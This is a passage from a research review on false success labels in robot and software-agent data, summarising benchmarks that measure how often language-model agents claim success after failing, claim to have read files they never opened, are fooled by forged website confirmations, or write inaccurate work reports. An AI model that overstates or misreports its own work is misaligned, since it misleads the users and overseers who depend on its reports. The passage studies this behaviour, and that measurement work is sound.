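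Bedi warns that the joint results are upper bounds, but the camera results benefit from the simulator too. Finding a peg by its colour is easy in a rendered scene with a clear view, but on a real table a hand might block the view or another object might have the same colour. A later section covers whether general-purpose vision models do better on such footage. The comparison does support Bedi's conclusion that removing false successes from a dataset will generally require evidence from outside the robot's body.

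### The right motion under the wrong instruction

Both of Bedi's tasks have a fixed goal, so the only question is whether the robot achieved it. In a dataset with many tasks, a robot can also succeed at something other than what its stored instruction describes. For example, an operator might pick up a bottle and correctly mark that task a success, while the instruction in the file is "place bottle in box". Anyone who trains on the file then gets a false success, and a check for clumsy or interrupted motion would not find it because the motion was fine.

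*Auditing Instruction—Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (Holk, Takanami and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding such episodes. The method assumes that most labels in the dataset are right and that recordings of the same task resemble each other. It treats an episode as suspicious if it looks like the episodes of some other task.

Holk and colleagues measured resemblance using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar behaviour. A pretrained video model computed an embedding from each camera's recording, and a small network computed one from the robot's joint data and commands. The researchers trained the small network on the dataset they were auditing, but without using the instructions, so wrong labels could not affect it.

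For each camera and for the joint data, the method makes two estimates of which task the episode shows. The first is a weighted vote over the labels of the 30 most similar episodes, with closer episodes counting for more. The second averages the embeddings of all episodes that share a task label and favours the task whose average is nearest. The method then takes the geometric mean of the two estimates and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a task gets a high probability only if it scores well in both.

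The cameras and the joint data may disagree, and some of them may have nothing useful to contribute, for example if the arm blocked a camera's view. The method therefore gives each source $m$ a reliability score:

$$r_m = 1 - \frac{H(p_m)}{\log C}$$

Here $p_m$ is the source's set of probabilities for the $C$ possible tasks, and $H$ is entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. The score is 1 if the source puts all its probability on one task and 0 if it considers every task equally likely. The combined probability of a task $y$ is the product of the sources' probabilities, each raised to the power of its reliability and then rescaled:

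$$p(y) \propto \prod_m p_m(y)^{r_m}$$

If the most probable task differs from the stored label, the method flags the episode and proposes that task as the correction.

In the bottle example, suppose there are only two possible tasks, "pick" and "place". The head camera is blocked and gives each task 50%, so its reliability is 0 and it has no influence. The wrist camera gives "pick" 90%, for a reliability of 0.53, and the joint data give it 70%, for a reliability of 0.12. The combined probability of "pick" is 78%. Since the stored label is "place", the method flags the episode.

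### How well the mismatch audit works

Holk and colleagues tested the method on datasets in which they had deliberately changed 30% of the task labels. Four sets came from LIBERO, a simulated household benchmark, and the team corrupted each in two ways. In one, they picked episodes that already resembled a different task and gave them that task's label. In the other, they changed labels within one group of similar episodes per task, to imitate an annotator's systematic mistake. Two more sets came from real robots. "Table" has 1,260 demonstrations of short actions with a mug or a sheet of paper, and "Bottle-mug" has 2,980 demonstrations in which an operator picks up and places a bottle or a mug.

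| Data | F1 | AUROC | Right correction proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, eight tests | 88.9 to 100 | 99.0 to 100 | 100% |
| Bottle-mug, real robot | 91.8 | 99.9 | 97.9% |
| Table, real robot | 94.3 | 99.6 | 94.9% |

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged episodes that really are bad, with recall, the share of bad episodes that the method flags. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad episode gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. Both are shown here on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column covers only the mismatches the method found. The team also adapted three existing methods for comparison, and their best F1 scores on the real-robot data were 66.8 for Bottle-mug and 79.9 for Table.

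The Bottle-mug F1 understates how well the method finds wrong instructions because it is also based on detecting episodes in which the operator neglected the head camera, leaving part of the scene out of view. These episodes make up about 10% of the set. The method caught 99.2% of the changed instructions but only 30% of the episodes with a neglected camera, and overall recall was 84.9%. With a stricter reliability threshold, it caught 77.8% of the camera problems, but precision fell from 99.9% to 97.3%.

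Joint data work much better here than in Bedi's peg task, though the two studies are too different to compare directly. On Bottle-mug, the method reached an F1 of 90.4 with joint data alone and 90.7 with cameras alone. The contrast is plausible because reaching up to a shelf for a bottle and setting a mug down on a table require different arm movements, whereas a successful insertion and a narrow failure can involve almost the same movement. Joint data may therefore show which task a robot attempted without reliably showing whether it succeeded.

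The LIBERO results probably overstate how well the method works. Holk and colleagues chose which labels to corrupt using the same video embeddings that the method uses to detect the corruption. They acknowledge that this and LIBERO's clearly separated tasks helped the method propose the right corrections. The real-robot tests are more convincing because they changed those labels at random, but random changes are still easier to catch than some human mistakes. If an annotator gave the same wrong instruction to every episode of one kind, the most similar episodes would all share the error, and comparing them would support the wrong label.

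None of these tests measures how common mismatches are in practice, which affects how useful the flags would be. A detector that catches 95% of mismatches and wrongly flags 3% of good episodes would have an F1 of about 94 on a set with 30% mismatches, and 93% of its flags would be right. If only 1% of the episodes were mismatched, 24% of its flags would be right, and a reviewer would spend most of the time on good episodes. The actual method might do better, because its neighbour votes would also be more reliable with fewer wrong labels in the dataset.

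The method would not find Bedi's false successes. A robot that carries a bottle to a box and lets go a little too early moves almost exactly like one that succeeds, so the episode would match its instruction and pass. A dataset with both kinds of error needs checks of both the outcome and the instruction.

The largest datasets are the hardest to audit this way, because the method needs a fixed list of tasks with several episodes for each. In NVIDIA's conversion of DROID, most successful episodes have their own task entry, so there are no other episodes with the same label to compare them with. Holk and colleagues suggest pooling evidence across instructions with similar meanings, but they leave this and tests on naturally occurring mistakes to future work.

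## How well do robots run by language models judge their own success?

A general-purpose language model can control a robot directly. It receives the instruction and camera images, issues a movement command or a short program, observes the result, and repeats this until it decides to stop. If its final report is used as the success label, that label is only as accurate as the model's judgement of the scene.

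Three benchmarks from 2026 measure in simulation how well these robots judge their own success. The share of failed episodes that end in a claim of success ranges from about 1% to 87% across models. Part of that range comes from differences between the models, and part comes from how an episode can end and how the model has to report the outcome.

### Achieving a task without reporting it

Chen and colleagues ran 20 models on the same 1,000 simulated episodes in VIGIL, the household test they published in May 2026. At each step, the model sees one first-person colour image and the text of up to 20 earlier turns. It can move, look up or down, act on the object at a chosen pixel, or submit a report, which ends the episode. It is not told whether an action worked. The tasks range from pointing at a visible object within 5 steps to moving an obstacle and using the object behind it within 40 steps.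 In one of the eight task families, the model only has to look at an object and report whether it is on or off, or open or closed.

Each model gets two scores, W and B. W is the share of episodes in which the task condition holds at the end. B is the share in which it holds and the model has also submitted a matching report. The difference between them is the share of episodes in which the model achieved the task but did not correctly report it.

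Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B have almost the same W (40.4% and 39.9%) but very different B (37.1% and 17.4%). The counts below show where the difference in B comes from.

| Episodes out of 1,000 | Doubao-Seed-1.8 | InternVL3.5-38B |
|---|---|---|
| Task achieved (W) | 404 | 399 |
| Achieved and correctly reported (B) | 371 | 174 |
| Achieved, wrong report | 16 | 24 |
| Achieved, no report | 17 | 201 |
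| Not achieved, reported as success | 353 | 49 |

InternVL completed 201 tasks without reporting success. After reaching the goal, it mostly kept issuing navigation commands until it ran out of steps. Slow reporting alone doesn't explain this, because when models correctly reported success, they did so on average within two steps of reaching the goal.

The last row matters more for anyone who wants to use the reports as labels, but B does not reflect it, because a failed episode counts as zero in B whether the model reports failure or claims success. Doubao has a much better B than InternVL, but it claimed success in 353 of its 596 failed episodes (59%), compared with 49 of 601 (8%) for InternVL.

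Doubao and InternVL are about equally good labellers if a missing report counts as a failure. In the seven task families where "success" is a valid answer, Doubao's reports have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.40, and InternVL's have 0.36 and 0.92, which gives balanced accuracies of 0.67 and 0.64. A training set built from Doubao's success reports would contain 624 episodes, 57% of them false successes, while one built from InternVL's would contain 154, 32% of them false successes.

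Other models are more prone to claiming success. Claude Sonnet 4 claimed success in 650 of 748 failed episodes (87%). Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has the highest W and B, claimed success in 225 of 423 failed episodes (53%), although it left only four achieved tasks unreported.

Depending on the model, 65% to 88% of the false success reports came when the model had made no measurable progress, meaning it had neither moved closer to the target nor changed any relevant object. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may misjudge the scene or may use the report as a way to exit, but their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The standard prompt includes two warnings against claiming success just because the scene looks plausible. Removing both changed B by at most 4.8 points in any of the 20 open-weight setups they retested, so the wording of the prompt seems to matter little.

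B also depends on whether a model follows the reporting format. RoboBrain2.5-4B scored a W of 94.4% and a B of 0% on the on-or-off and open-or-closed questions because it answered only "success" or "fail". Changing the format could fix that kind of error, but it wouldn't help with a model that moves on from a finished task.

### Attempts that run out of time

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) tested newer models on 25 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot. The model calls tools or writes Python programs to move the arms. It receives colour images, the position of each arm, the outcome of each motion, and readings of which fingers are touching something, but not what they are touching. To stop, it calls the function `done` and fills in a true-or-false field for whether it succeeded. The instructions tell it to call `done` when it has finished or cannot continue.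 A hidden verifier then scores the attempt.

The team tested nine configurations, each a model combined with a harness, the software that passes images and commands between the model and the robot. Each configuration made three attempts at every task, or 75 in total. These are the results for the three most successful:

| What the agent claimed | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Claude Opus 5, team's own harness | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code |
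|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 20 | 38 | 41 |
| Claimed success | 3 (15.0%) | 13 (34.2%) | 11 (26.8%) |
| Reported failure | 14 (70.0%) | 14 (36.8%) | 12 (29.3%) |
| Made no claim | 3 (15.0%) | 11 (28.9%) | 18 (43.9%) |

Astra's self-reports look the most accurate here, but the samples are small. The 95% intervals overlap, at about 5% to 36% for Astra's 3 in 20 and 21% to 50% for the 13 in 38. Repeated attempts at the same task also tend to go wrong in the same way, so the real uncertainty is larger than these intervals.

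A dataset that stores only success or failure has no label for the attempts in the last row, which ended without a claim. Each attempt has a limit on tool calls and on simulated time, and every attempt without a claim in this table ended at one of those limits. Across the nine configurations, 345 of the 491 failed attempts (70%) ended with no claim. Claude Sonnet 5 claimed success in only 1 of its 73 failures, but this is weak evidence that it judges its own success well, because it made no claim in 70 of its 75 attempts, and 69 of those 70 hit a limit.

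A fairer comparison leaves out the attempts that ended without a claim. Agents claimed success in 74 (51%) of the 146 failed attempts in which they stated an outcome. Astra did so in 3 of 17, and Opus 5 did so in 13 of 27 in the team's harness and 11 of 23 in Claude Code. This comparison is still imperfect, because agents that ran out of time might have made false claims at a different rate from those that stopped by choice.

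The agents rarely left a success unreported. Of the 184 attempts in which they achieved the task, they made no claim in nine and reported failure in two. Labeling every missing claim as a failure would therefore introduce few errors here, but it would mislabel half of the tasks that InternVL achieved in VIGIL. The safest choice is to store "no claim" as a separate value.

### Agents that nearly always declare the task done

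*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026) found much higher rates with two of the strongest agents available, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra. Each was tested on 30 simulated tasks, from the Tower of Hanoi to inserting a graphics card. The study is mainly about the robot's interface, so each agent tried every task through 13 sets of commands, such as setting joint angles or calling a ready-made "pick" skill. Scoring code used the logged motion of the objects to determine the outcome of each attempt.

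Claude Code declared the task complete in 82.1% of its failed episodes, and Codex in 70.9%. The published percentages correspond to 96 of 117 failures for Claude Code and 78 of 110 for Codex, out of 390 episodes each. They also imply that both agents declared the task complete in every successful episode. Used as success labels, these declarations have a sensitivity of 1 but a specificity of only 0.18 for Claude Code and 0.29 for Codex. The balanced accuracies are 0.59 and 0.65, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

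In one failed episode, Codex had to stand dominoes in a row so that a pendulum would topple them onto a bell. Codex mentioned in its closing message that a blue domino had fallen over, but still declared the task done. A dataset that kept only the final status would falsely label the episode a success and omit the message's clue to the failure.

### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the difference comes from the choice of denominator. The table gives three error rates for the same false claims, calculated from the published counts and percentages.

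| Agent and benchmark | Share of failures | Share of success claims | Share of all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex, CodeActionBench | 15.0% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, team's own harness, CodeActionBench | 34.2% | 26.5% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, CodeActionBench | 26.8% | 26.8% | 14.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex, RUIBench | 70.9% | 21.8% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, RUIBench | 82.1% | 26.0% | 24.6% |

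When Claude Code failed, it was about three times as likely to claim success in RUIBench as in CodeActionBench. However, the share of its success claims that were false was almost the same in both, at about one in four, because it also had more true successes to report in RUIBench. It succeeded in 70% of its RUIBench episodes and 45% of its CodeActionBench attempts. Training only on episodes labelled as successes would therefore include about one bad episode in four in either case.

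False claims make up a larger share of success claims when the robot performs worse. Bai and colleagues also ran 650 episodes on a real arm, with an operator judging the outcome. Claude Code succeeded in 39.4% and Codex in 56.9%. They report claim rates only for simulation, but if the agents claimed success at the same rates on the real arm, 56% of Claude Code's claims and 35% of Codex's would be false.

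Astra's rates differ between the benchmarks on all three measures, so the denominator can't explain the whole difference. Both benchmarks ran Astra in Codex at high reasoning effort, so the cause must lie mainly in the tasks or the set-up. The way agents report their results may contribute. In CodeActionBench, an agent can stop and state that it failed in the same call. In RUIBench, it has to either declare the task done or give up, and an agent that has finished its plan with an imperfect result may not regard that as giving up. The fallen domino fits this explanation, but the benchmarks differ in too many other ways to test it.

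Another possible explanation is how visible the failures are. In the Tower of Hanoi, every move has to be legal, and a photograph of the finished tower can't show whether any were illegal. Other errors are too small for the cameras to show clearly. When an agent folds a T-shirt in RUIBench, a 2 cm misalignment covers only about eight pixels in the head camera's image. In CodeActionBench, by contrast, the team couldn't confirm that the arm had reached the right area in 280 of the 491 failures. Such failures should be easier to notice, but models can miss obvious ones too, as they did in VIGIL when they claimed success after making no progress.

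Comparing VIGIL and RUIBench gives no evidence that agents with more information make fewer false claims of success. VIGIL's models get only images. RUIBench's agents also get depth measurements, object detection and fresh images after every reply that moves an arm, yet they still claim success in most of their failures.

The model also matters. VIGIL gives every model the same episodes, images and reporting format, but the share of failures that models claim as successes still ranges from 8% for InternVL to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4. A false-claim rate therefore applies to a model in a particular set-up and can't be predicted from either alone.

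*RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides 22 long tasks into subtasks, such as placing a plate in a laboratory machine, closing its lid and turning a knob. Agents wrongly claimed success on 24% (Astra) to 39% (Claude Opus 5) of the subtasks they attempted. These figures look milder than RUIBench's because the denominator also includes subtasks that succeeded. Astra failed a little over 40% of its attempted subtasks when it used the benchmark's 3D visual interface, so a false-claim rate of 24% would mean that it claimed success on more than half of the subtasks it failed.

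### Does it help to check each action?

One remedy is to tell the agent when an action fails. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks after each grasp and each placement, based on the gripper's state and camera measurements. In one version, the software reported failed actions to the agent, and in another it also retried them. Each version ran for 60 episodes, and the counts are calculated from the published percentages.

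| Version | Tasks achieved | Failures | False claims | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 44 | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| Failed actions reported | 44 | 16 | 13 | 81.2% |
| Failed actions reported and retried | 40 | 20 | 15 | 75.0% |

The modest fall in the percentages is not good evidence that the checks reduced false claims. With retries, the agent made 15 false claims, one more than with no check, and the share fell because the number of failures rose from 16 to 20. Differences of one or two episodes could easily be chance. The retries rarely worked, and only 2 of 32 corrections recovered a failed grasp.

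The share of failures claimed as successes can also rise when performance improves. In a separate comparison of 90 episodes per version, Bai and colleagues let Claude Code write programs that could observe the scene while running, instead of issuing one action at a time. The share rose from 71.1% to 86.4%, even though the success rate rose from 57.8% to 75.6% and the number of false claims fell from 27 to 19.

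In a similar experiment in VIGIL, Chen and colleagues told the models after each action whether the target was out of reach and whether something had blocked their path. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, W rose by 13.9 points and B by 13.0, while false reports fell by 9.2. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23.0 points, but the share of episodes in which it ran out of steps without reporting rose by 8.5, and B rose by only 0.9. InternVL barely changed. The feedback helped most when a model already tended to report what it had achieved and mainly struggled to complete the task.

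Checks on individual actions can miss failures because a robot can carry out every action correctly and still fail the task. In RUIBench's tic-tac-toe task, an agent might pick up its piece and place it where it intended, but in a square that doesn't complete a row. The grasp and the placement would both pass. The checks were also sometimes wrong, agreeing with human labels on 97.3% of grasps but only 80.0% of placements, and placements often decide the outcome.

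Astra continued to make false claims even when its performance improved. Its score on five tasks rose from 53.5% to 73.0% when Sharma and colleagues first gave it a recording of one successful attempt to study.

The alternative is a task-level check, which compares the final result with the original instruction. *Agentic Scaling of Embodied Tasks in Simulation for Synthetic Data Collection* (2026) uses one to decide whether a simulated episode succeeded. An episode $\rho$ passes a task $\tau$ only if the goal $G$ and the constraints $C$ on how the robot may reach it are both satisfied:

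$$S(\rho;\tau) = \mathbb{I}[G(\rho) \wedge C(\rho)]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Finishing a single skill, such as a grasp, doesn't count. For tasks with a required order, $G$ can also cover intermediate states, so the check could catch an illegal move in the Tower of Hanoi.

Outside a simulator, a task-level check usually has to rely on images. *ProactiveVLA* (2026) uses a separate model that has no access to the planner's reasoning. This model checks the proposed task and the completion claim against images from before and after the attempt. Under its instructions, a "success" message from a tool, contact with an object or a completed movement is not enough to establish success. If the robot touched a stove knob but the images show no change in the knob or the stove, the model must answer "failed" or "uncertain".

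Bai and colleagues found some evidence that a separate check of the scene helps catch false claims of success. They gave a fresh instance of GPT-6 Astra only the instruction, a hint and the last images the agent had received. It recognised the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, and confirmed 95.4% and 98.7% of their true ones. Codex also runs on GPT-6 Astra, so an inability to see the failure can't explain all of its false claims. It had made 92.1% of them without looking at the scene again.

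These figures come from 23 of the 30 tasks, which the team selected because the model could recognise success from the last images. The model rejected many successful attempts at six of the other tasks, including playing a tune on a xylophone and identifying an acid, where the last image doesn't show what the robot did.

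## How often do software agents claim success they did not achieve?

A robot can misjudge its own success because a camera image leaves out part of the scene. Software agents can usually read the exact contents of the databases, files and web pages they work on, yet they also make many false claims of success. In Advani's data from June 2026, agents claimed success at the end of anywhere from 3% of failed episodes in simulated telecom support to 76% in simulated personal apps. Other studies count false statements about the agent's work, which can occur even when the task succeeded.

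### What counts as a claim

An agent can claim completion in the closing messages and status fields described earlier. It can also do so by taking a "done" action, which ends the episode, or, if it is a coding agent, by writing a work report that describes what it changed and checked.

A "done" action is the weakest evidence that an agent is claiming success. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, tested agents that operate websites through a browser. These agents can stop by sending a final message or by declaring the task infeasible. Yin and colleagues count any final message as a declaration that the task is finished, even if it doesn't claim success, so an agent that wrote "I could not find the order" would still have ended with a "done" action.

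How much a status field tells an auditor depends on the software around the model. AppWorld is a simulated set of personal apps for email, shopping, payments and music, with test code that checks the final state. Its agents are supposed to write a status to a database when they finish. Advani counted what four agent designs wrote:

| Agent design | "success" | "fail" | No status |
|---|---|---|---|
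| react | 1,503 | 0 | 837 |
| plan_exec | 1,099 | 0 | 1,241 |
| full_code_refl | 1,224 | 293 | 823 |
| ipfuncall | 790 | 161 | 219 |

In the first two designs, every status is "success", so the value can't separate achieved tasks from failed ones. Only a missing status might be informative, because it means the agent stopped partway. The models were able to write "fail", since they did so in the other designs. Anyone who plans to use a status field as a label should first count how often it takes each value.

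### Personal apps: three in four stated outcomes wrong among failures

In the two AppWorld designs that sometimes wrote "fail", 1,879 failed episodes had a status, and in 1,425 of them (75.8%) it was "success".

That denominator leaves out the 1,042 episodes in which these designs wrote no status. If all of those failed, as they probably did, 49% of failures would have a false "success" status. The counts also imply that 71% of the 2,014 "success" statuses were false and that every "fail" was correct. Among episodes with a status, the labels have a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0.24 and a balanced accuracy of 0.62, which is close to that of the robot agents' completion claims in RUIBench.

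The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, which date from 2023 and 2024, so the 75.8% is a poor guide to how often current agents do this, though it shows that the problem is not new. The rate also varied by app: it was 94.5% for Spotify tasks and 65.2% for Amazon tasks. Advani suggests that failures are harder to hide in Amazon tasks because the agent has to place an order or make a payment.

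### Customer service: nearly half of failures in two domains

Advani's other source is tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service test. A language model plays the customer, the agent looks up and changes records, and scoring code compares the final state of the records with the expected one. The 9,876 episodes come from the benchmark's public leaderboard and cover eight models from late 2025 and early 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

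| Domain | Episodes | Failures | False success | Admitted failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The last three columns are shares of failures. (Advani's text rounds the retail rate to 48%.) Most episodes succeeded, so a claim of success was usually true. If every successful episode ended with a claim, about 7% of all claims were false, compared with 71% in AppWorld. This difference matters more than the shares of failures when filtering episodes for a training set.

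False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures, 30% to 35% of each of the two Claude models' failures, and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's.

These agents have no status field, so Advani classified their closing messages using two lists of phrases. One list contains claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set". The other contains admissions and handovers, such as "I cannot" and "transferring you to a human agent". A failed episode counts as a false success if its closing message matches only the first list, an admitted failure if it matches only the second, and unclear if it matches both or neither.

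A person then read 200 of the failed episodes and confirmed 92 of the 100 labeled as false successes and 91 of the 100 labeled as admitted failures. Most disagreements were over messages that the reader found ambiguous. The sample left out the unclear episodes, so the check doesn't measure how many of those were false successes.

Matching phrases can count a true statement as a false success. Suppose a customer asks for a refund and a change of address, and the agent processes the refund but forgets the address. The message "your refund has been processed" is true, but the episode counts as a false success because the final state is wrong. That is the right count if the message serves as a success label, but it overstates how often agents report things that didn't happen. Similarly, the second list includes "shall I proceed?", so an agent that simply stopped to ask permission counts as having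 admitted failure. The rates also depend on the benchmark's scoring code being right, which a later section examines.

### Does the customer's ability to check explain the telecom rate?

In airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records. In telecom tasks, which involve troubleshooting a device, the simulated customer can also act and see whether the problem is gone. Advani suggests that this independent check may keep false successes down to 3%, but treats this as a hypothesis because telecom is the only domain with such a check and has only 15 false successes.

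The phrase lists could also explain the low rate, since they fit refunds and bookings better than repairs. "Your mobile data works again" matches neither list, so a false claim in those words would be labeled unclear. Even if all the unclear telecom episodes were false successes, the rate would be only 21%. Some episodes labeled as admitted failures might also be false claims, since "I am sorry for the trouble, your data works again" matches the second list. If the 9% error rate from the human check applied to telecom, and every error were a missed false success, the rate would reach about 28%. This is still well below the 45% for airlines, so the difference between the domains is probably real.

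Its cause is less clear. Telecom agents succeeded in 89% of episodes, compared with 78% in the other two domains, so the remaining failures may be unusually hard cases that end with the agent handing over to a person. A failed repair is also easier to notice than a missing database entry, whoever checks it. Running the same telecom tasks with and without the customer's ability to check could test Advani's suggestion.

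### Claims to have read files that the agent never opened

In all of these cases, a false success requires a failed task. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. In its test, OverclaimBench, an agent is told to review a set of files, write a short brief and report how it scoped the review. The task might be to audit the code of a billing service, check 240 mathematical proofs or plan a software team's next few weeks of work. All the files fit in each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

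The study, published in September 2026, covers 1,140 reviews by 12 models. A program counted a file as touched if the review's record showed that at least one line found only in that file had reached the agent or one of its subagents (helper agents that it starts itself). This rule is generous, since one line out of hundreds is enough, but agents still left at least one file untouched in 774 reviews (67.9%).

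A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each incomplete review with the list of untouched files and classified whether the agent had admitted the gap, not mentioned it, or falsely claimed to have read everything.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Gap admitted | Gap undisclosed | False claim of full review | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
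| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |
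| All | 774 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 80% |

Each model did 100 reviews, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did 40 because it refused the three tasks that involved code. Smyth and colleagues call a review misleading if the agent made a false claim or did not disclose the gap. By that definition, 622 of the 774 incomplete reviews (80.4%) were misleading.

Audits of completion claims should count explicit false claims separately from omissions. Grok-4.6 and Claude Fable 5 produced misleading reviews at almost the same rate, but Fable nearly always made an explicit false claim, while Grok usually didn't mention the files it had skipped. A program that searches reports for statements such as "I reviewed every file" would therefore catch most of Fable's misleading reviews and few of Grok's. More than half of all claims of a full review were false. There were 409 false claims and at most 366 true ones, because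 agents touched every file in only 366 reviews.

OverclaimBench measures whether the agent did the work it reported, regardless of whether its result is correct. An agent that opened 180 of the 240 proofs and wrote that it had checked them all has overclaimed, even if its verdict on the proofs is right, while an agent that opened all 240 and missed an error has not. This makes overclaiming easier to measure, because the report can be checked against the record of the agent's actions without deciding what a good review would have concluded. But the 80% figure is not an error rate for success labels, because an agent that overclaimed may still have reached the right result.

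Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, such as a billing service that stored full card numbers. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects they could have found, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but they disclosed that their review was partial. These comparisons pool tasks of different difficulty, so they don't show how many more defects any one agent would have found by reading further.

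The rates apply to long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues chose large sets of files partly because smaller ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

They also ran 1,200 further reviews with six of the models, requiring the agent to use subagents in half and prohibiting it in the other half. Among incomplete reviews, the misleading share rose from 80.7% without subagents to 93.8% with them, and Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents don't improve honesty. But there were fewer incomplete reviews with subagents (195, down from 342), so the number of misleading reviews still fell, from about 276 to 183.

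### When the website confirms a change it never made

Unlike reading a file, many actions depend on a response from another system. For the September 2026 browser study, Yin and colleagues built copies of seven kinds of website, including an email service, a shop and a stock-trading site. Their benchmark, BreakingWeb, runs each of 519 tasks twice, once on the normal site and once with a change that makes the task harder, such as near-identical products, slow responses or temporary errors. Scoring code reads the site's database at the end, so the agent's own message doesn't affect the score.

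One change makes the site discard a form the agent submits but still return a normal confirmation, sometimes with a green "Saved" banner. The site works normally again after a set number of these fake confirmations, so an agent that reloads the page and notices that its submission wasn't saved can recover by repeating the action.

Six agents that read the page as text encountered forged signs of success in 504 runs and failed in 354 of them (70%). Failure rates ranged from 62% to 94% across the models, which included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return for an order, received a forged confirmation and declared the task finished at step 5 without checking the order's status.

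The same agents also failed about 44% of tasks on the unchanged sites, so the forgery accounts for only part of the 70%. Two other results isolate its effect better. When the only change to a task was a silently discarded request, the success rate was 51.5 percentage points lower than on the normal version. Yin and colleagues also varied the number of forged responses from zero to three, and all three agents tested succeeded less often with each increase.

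Across all the types of change, 54% to 85% of the runs that text-reading agents ended with a "done" action had failed, depending on the agent. Four of the six agents ended at least 99% of their runs this way, so their "done" action is almost as uninformative as the status field in AppWorld's first two designs. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended only about 65% of their runs with "done", but they were no more accurate when they did, with 55% and 58% of those runs failing.

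Yin and colleagues classify 75% of these agents' failures as "belief failures", in which the agent ended the run as finished without making every change the task required. They exclude failures that didn't fit their categories from that percentage, and they count separately the runs in which the agent made every required change but also altered something it should have left alone. For an audit of success labels, those runs are false successes too. With them included, at least 82% of all 2,091 failures ended with a "done" action.

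The changes were deliberately difficult, so none of these figures estimates how often agents fail on ordinary websites. But people could still usually complete the altered tasks. On 140 of the tasks, their success rate fell by 10 points, from 76.4% on the normal sites to 66.4% on the altered ones. The six agents' success rates fell by an average of 22.9 points on the full set.

### Reports from real coding sessions

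Benchmarks can't show how common false claims are in everyday work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied this in SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents in public software projects. The researchers randomly selected 500 sessions and sought one report from each. They had 435 reports after excluding sessions without a usable report and reports outside the study's scope. One researcher compared each report with the record of what the agent had done before writing it, and another verified the annotations.

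They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.2%). Of these reports, 62 contained one such claim, 43 two, and 57 three or more.

This figure is the share of reports with at least one statement that goes beyond the record, including a wrong number of files or a faulty explanation of a bug. The share that falsely claim completion is probably lower, and the figure does not measure how often tasks failed. It may also miss some false statements, because Yang and colleagues could not verify or refute some claims from the records, and they did not count a report if its only doubtful claims were of that kind. The projects belong to developers who chose to log their sessions publicly, and failed sessions may be missing because abandoned work often leaves no public log.

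Yang and colleagues used a separate sample to find out what the false claims are about. They started with 1,221 passages that an earlier study had marked as inaccurate self-reporting, and kept cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was false or corrected it. They then classified the 339 claims whose truth they could determine from the records.

| What was wrong | Claims | Share |
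|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% |
| Misreported observations, such as test results or counts | 45 | 13.3% |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% |
| Evidence from the wrong file, object or version | 28 | 8.3% |

Some claims fall into more than one category. The shares probably overrepresent errors that are easy to notice, such as a feature that doesn't work, because every case needed a user who noticed the problem and an agent that conceded it. Wrong explanations are probably underrepresented, since they may never come up again.

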